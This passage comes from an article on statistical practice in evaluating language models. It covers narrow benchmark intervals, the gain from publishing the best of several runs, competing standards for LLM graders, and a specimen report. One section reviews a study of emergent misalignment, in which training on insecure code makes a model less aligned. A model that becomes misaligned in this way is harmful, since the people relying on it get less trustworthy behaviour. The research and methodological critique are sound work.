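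According to Messing, the well-known benchmarks MLE-bench and PaperBench, which test AI agents on machine-learning research, give only this kind of interval, with standard errors from reruns alone. SWE-bench, a test of software engineering, gives no interval. Messing also quotes OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a report on the model's safety and abilities. In it, OpenAI describes resampling "model attempts per problem" and acknowledges that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals".

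The intervals on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard also account only for variation between reruns of the same tasks. They are therefore narrower than those in Messing's reanalysis, which covers 22,198 attempts by 17 models at 89 tasks, using six harnesses. As a result, the leaderboard's intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking, while Messing's separated none.

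The harness matters because each one suits some models better than others. Messing estimates that this effect has a standard deviation of 3.5 points. If two models are compared with one harness, the effect alone gives their gap a margin of error of

1.96 × √(2 × 3.5²) = 9.7 points

and adding tasks cannot reduce it.

Two models' scores can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. If the scores have independent errors and equal standard errors, the intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.9 standard errors, but the gap is significant once it exceeds 2.8. Some of the 16 pairs could therefore still differ. Reporting an interval for the gap itself avoids this problem.

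The leaderboard's narrow intervals are also correct for a limited question, such as which model would do better on the same 89 tasks with the same harness. Messing advises readers to treat them as lower bounds on the uncertainty. Researchers can prevent the confusion by stating after each interval what varied and what stayed fixed.

### Publishing the best of several runs

An ordinary interval also assumes that the team would have published the result whatever it was. If the team runs an evaluation K times and publishes only the best score, luck raises that score by an expected

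gain = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)] × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one run, and each Z is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution. The expected maximum is 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five and 2.0 for 27. In the running example, the gap has a standard deviation of 3.1 points between rounds of grading, so publishing the best of five rounds would add about 3.6 points to Y's lead without any change in Y.

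Messing chose K = 27 because Singh and colleagues had reported in 2025 that 27 private variants of Llama 4 were tested on Chatbot Arena before its launch, and that only the best score was published. The table gives the expected gain from publishing only the best score when the variants are of equal quality, in Elo points, the unit of the Arena's ratings.

| Source of the verdicts | 4,676 matches, median 163 per model | Projection for 3,464 votes per model |
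|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 45 | 10 |
| One grader, one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three graders, five prompts | 32 | 7 |

A model that gains 41 points should win about 56% of matches against a model that was previously its equal. More votes average out the luck in which voters and matches were chosen, but they don't remove the preferences of a single grader using a single prompt.

The 41 points are a projection based on the assumption that every variant gets a fresh draw of all the noise, including the noise from the choice of grader and prompt. The gain should be smaller on a leaderboard that fixes both, because a developer can't choose a favourable combination and variants of one model will share much of the grader's bias. The risk is greatest when a team grades its own systems, because it can choose the prompt and the grader after seeing the results. Messing cites a data-labelling experiment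 by Baumann and colleagues in which a deliberate choice of model and prompt could reverse the sign of 68% of the statistically significant effects.

Picking the highest-scoring of several variants tends to overstate how good it is, so a team can test it again on new questions and publish the new score. The report should also state how many variants, prompts, graders and runs the team tried.

### Where the proposed standards agree and conflict

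Several researchers have proposed rules for what a team should check and report. Google published its own guidance in October 2026, described in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026).

| | Norman and colleagues | Yagubyan | Zhu | Google, according to Lagonsin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats | At least 3, at temperature zero, with caching off | 10, 20 or 50, depending on the stakes | None required | Several, number not given |
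| Human labels | Kappa or alpha next to raw agreement | Not required | Rates of false acceptance and false rejection | Chance-corrected agreement with experts |
| Graders | One is enough | At least 2, except in the lowest tier | One is enough | At least 2 different models |
| Answer order | Grade both orders and report the bias | Randomise | Not covered | No test described |
| Other checks | At least 2 benchmarks, one based on preference and one on correctness | Results by task category; pairwise and pointwise grading from the middle tier up | Spread of the answers next to any reliability coefficient | Separate graders for separate criteria |

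All but Yagubyan require a comparison with human or other gold labels, and none of them accepts raw agreement alone. Google considers it insufficient because a lenient grader looks accurate when most of the test answers are good.

Zhu's version is the most useful to a reader because it shows which way the grader errs. Two of the four reporting lines are for the spread of the answers and the reliability coefficient's value on the correct labels, because such a coefficient can describe the answers more than the grader. Another is a warning against reading the dependability coefficient as an accuracy. In Zhu's study, that coefficient was 0.60 for a grader whose pass or fail decisions were right 92.8% of the time, and only 0.54 for the correct labels.

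The remaining line gives the grader's error rates, overall and for each criterion. In Zhu's worked example, five of the 130 criteria account for 25 of the grader's 85 errors, so the team knows which ones to rewrite. The example's 92.8% covers only the 180 answers that received readable verdicts. It falls to 79.5% if the grader's 30 unreadable replies count as errors.

In the last of Norman and colleagues' five steps, a grader with self-agreement above 0.95 should also have a position bias below 0.10. This rule catches the two worst cases in their data, but the limit is generous enough that DeepSeek V3.2 falls under it with a bias of 0.094. A report should also give the position flip rate, because many flips in opposite directions can cancel out and leave a low bias, as they did for Minimax M2.7. The protocol is meant for approving a grader, not for reporting a comparison, so none of its steps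 calls for an interval around the systems' scores.

The standards disagree most about repeats. Yagubyan asks for at least 10, with 20 for publication and 50 for a leaderboard or model release. This conflicts with Anand and Messing's calculations that a budget is better spent on more graders than on repeats. Zhu objects that repeats with one prompt measure only sampling randomness. In an early pilot, Zhu's grader gave each of 20 answers the same score in both runs, which yields a perfect coefficient whether or not the scores are right.

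Yagubyan's figure of 11 votes for a 95% match also doesn't fit the recommended settings, because it comes from grading at a temperature of 1 and the two lower tiers specify temperature zero. At temperature zero, a single verdict already matched the most common one about 95% of the time. Elsewhere in the paper, Yagubyan suggests three to five repeats at that setting, close to Norman and colleagues' minimum of three.

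The variance components from the earlier planning example, with 30 items on a five-point scale, show what each approach achieves:

| Design | Calls per system | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| One grader, one score per answer | 30 | 0.78 points |
| One grader, 20 scores | 600 | 0.74 |
| Two graders, 20 scores each | 1,200 | 0.56 |
| Four graders, one score each | 120 | 0.46 |

Four graders scoring each item once do better than two graders scoring each item 20 times, with a tenth of the calls. For a claim about one named grader, scoring 120 items once gives a minimum detectable difference of 0.24 points, while scoring 30 items 20 times gives 0.40.

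The standards conflict less if repeats and extra graders serve different purposes. Three repeats on a sample of the answers are enough to report repeatability, and the comparison itself can use one score from each of several graders. Where individual verdicts matter, Yagubyan also suggests screening with 5 to 10 repeats and using 20 to 50 only for borderline cases.

For short answers, cost is a weak reason to avoid repeats. Yagubyan's middle tier would take 12,000 calls for the 100 questions in the running example. Norman and colleagues list a price of $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026. At 2,000 tokens per prompt, the input would cost $120, and long explanations from the grader would add to that. Having three people label all 200 answers would take 50 hours at five minutes per label. A team under pressure may therefore run the cheap repeats and skip the labels,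 although the labels are the only check on whether the verdicts are right.

### One paper that reports both kinds of agreement

In their study of emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein measured how well their grader agreed with itself and with another grader. They selected 100 of the tested models' completions, balanced between low, middle and high scores. Their grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each completion three times at temperature zero, with an intraclass correlation of 0.977. GPT-4.1-mini scored the same completions, and Krippendorff's alpha between the two graders was 0.627. The two graders' scores differed by an average of 2.27 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

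Giving both figures shows that the choice of grader affects the scores much more here than random variation does. If only the 0.977 had been given, the scores would have looked almost free of error. Both figures are probably higher than they would be for an ordinary sample, because balancing the scores increased their spread.

Schreiber and Goldstein note that 0.627 is just below the conventional threshold of 0.667, and offer the high self-agreement as reassurance. But when two graders disagree, self-agreement doesn't show which one is right, and the check included no human labels.

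They also tested whether the second grader's scores would support their main finding, that training on insecure code can make a model less aligned. On the 100 completions, both graders gave higher alignment scores to models trained on insecure code, by 1.04 and 0.54 points. This is the opposite of the main finding, but it isn't strong evidence against it, because the sample pooled models with and without the effect and was balanced by score. A better test would have the second grader score all the completions from one of the clearly affected models, such as DeepSeek-V3.1.

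### A specimen report

The sample write-up below covers the comparison of X and Y. The grader's first-round verdicts and the totals from the human labels come from the running example. The other results are invented.

| Part of the report | Content |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The evaluation does not show that Y is better than X. The grader passed Y more often, but people found the same number of good answers from each system. |
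| Scope | These versions of X and Y, on questions of this kind. The results do not compare the methods used to train them. |
| Test set | 100 questions drawn at random, with one answer from each system to each question. |
| Grader | Exact model version, with the full prompt and rubric attached. Pointwise, pass or fail, temperature zero, response caching off. All replies were readable. |
| Raw scores | X 62%, Y 70%. Only Y passed on 16 questions and only X on 8. |
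| Raw gap | 8 points (95% interval −1.5 to 17.5). The interval covers the choice of questions, with the grader and prompt fixed. |
| Sensitivity of the design | 80% power to detect a true gap of 13.5 points in the grader's pass rates. |
| Repeatability | Three rounds of grading, in which Y led by 8, 5 and 10 points. Two rounds disagreed on 9.5% of answers on average (alpha 0.79). The team chose in advance to publish the first round. |
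| Human labels | Three people labelled every answer without seeing the system's name or the grader's verdict, and the majority decided. X 60%, Y 60%. Only X was good on 10 questions and only Y on 10. Gap 0 points (95% interval −9 to 9, covering the choice of questions). |
| Grader's errors | It accepted 58 of 60 good answers from each system. It rejected 36 of 40 bad answers from X (90%, interval 76% to 97%) and 28 of 40 from Y (70%, interval 53% to 83%). Overall agreement with people was 90%, with a kappa of 0.79. |
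| Second grader | A model from another company passed 61% of X's answers and 63% of Y's, a gap of 2 points (interval −7 to 11). It agreed with the first grader on 86% of answers (kappa 0.70). |
| Everything tried | One prompt, two graders and one version of each system. All results appear here. |
| Not tested | Other wordings of the prompt, the effect of answer length, and new answers from X and Y. |

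The specimen gives no corrected score because people labelled every answer, and their labels provide the best estimate. If they had labelled only a sample of a larger test, the report would add a corrected gap, using separate error rates for X and Y.

The human labels show a gap of zero, but the interval extends nine points in either direction, so the systems may still differ in quality. At the same rate of disagreement between the systems, the team would need human labels on about 240 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of eight points.
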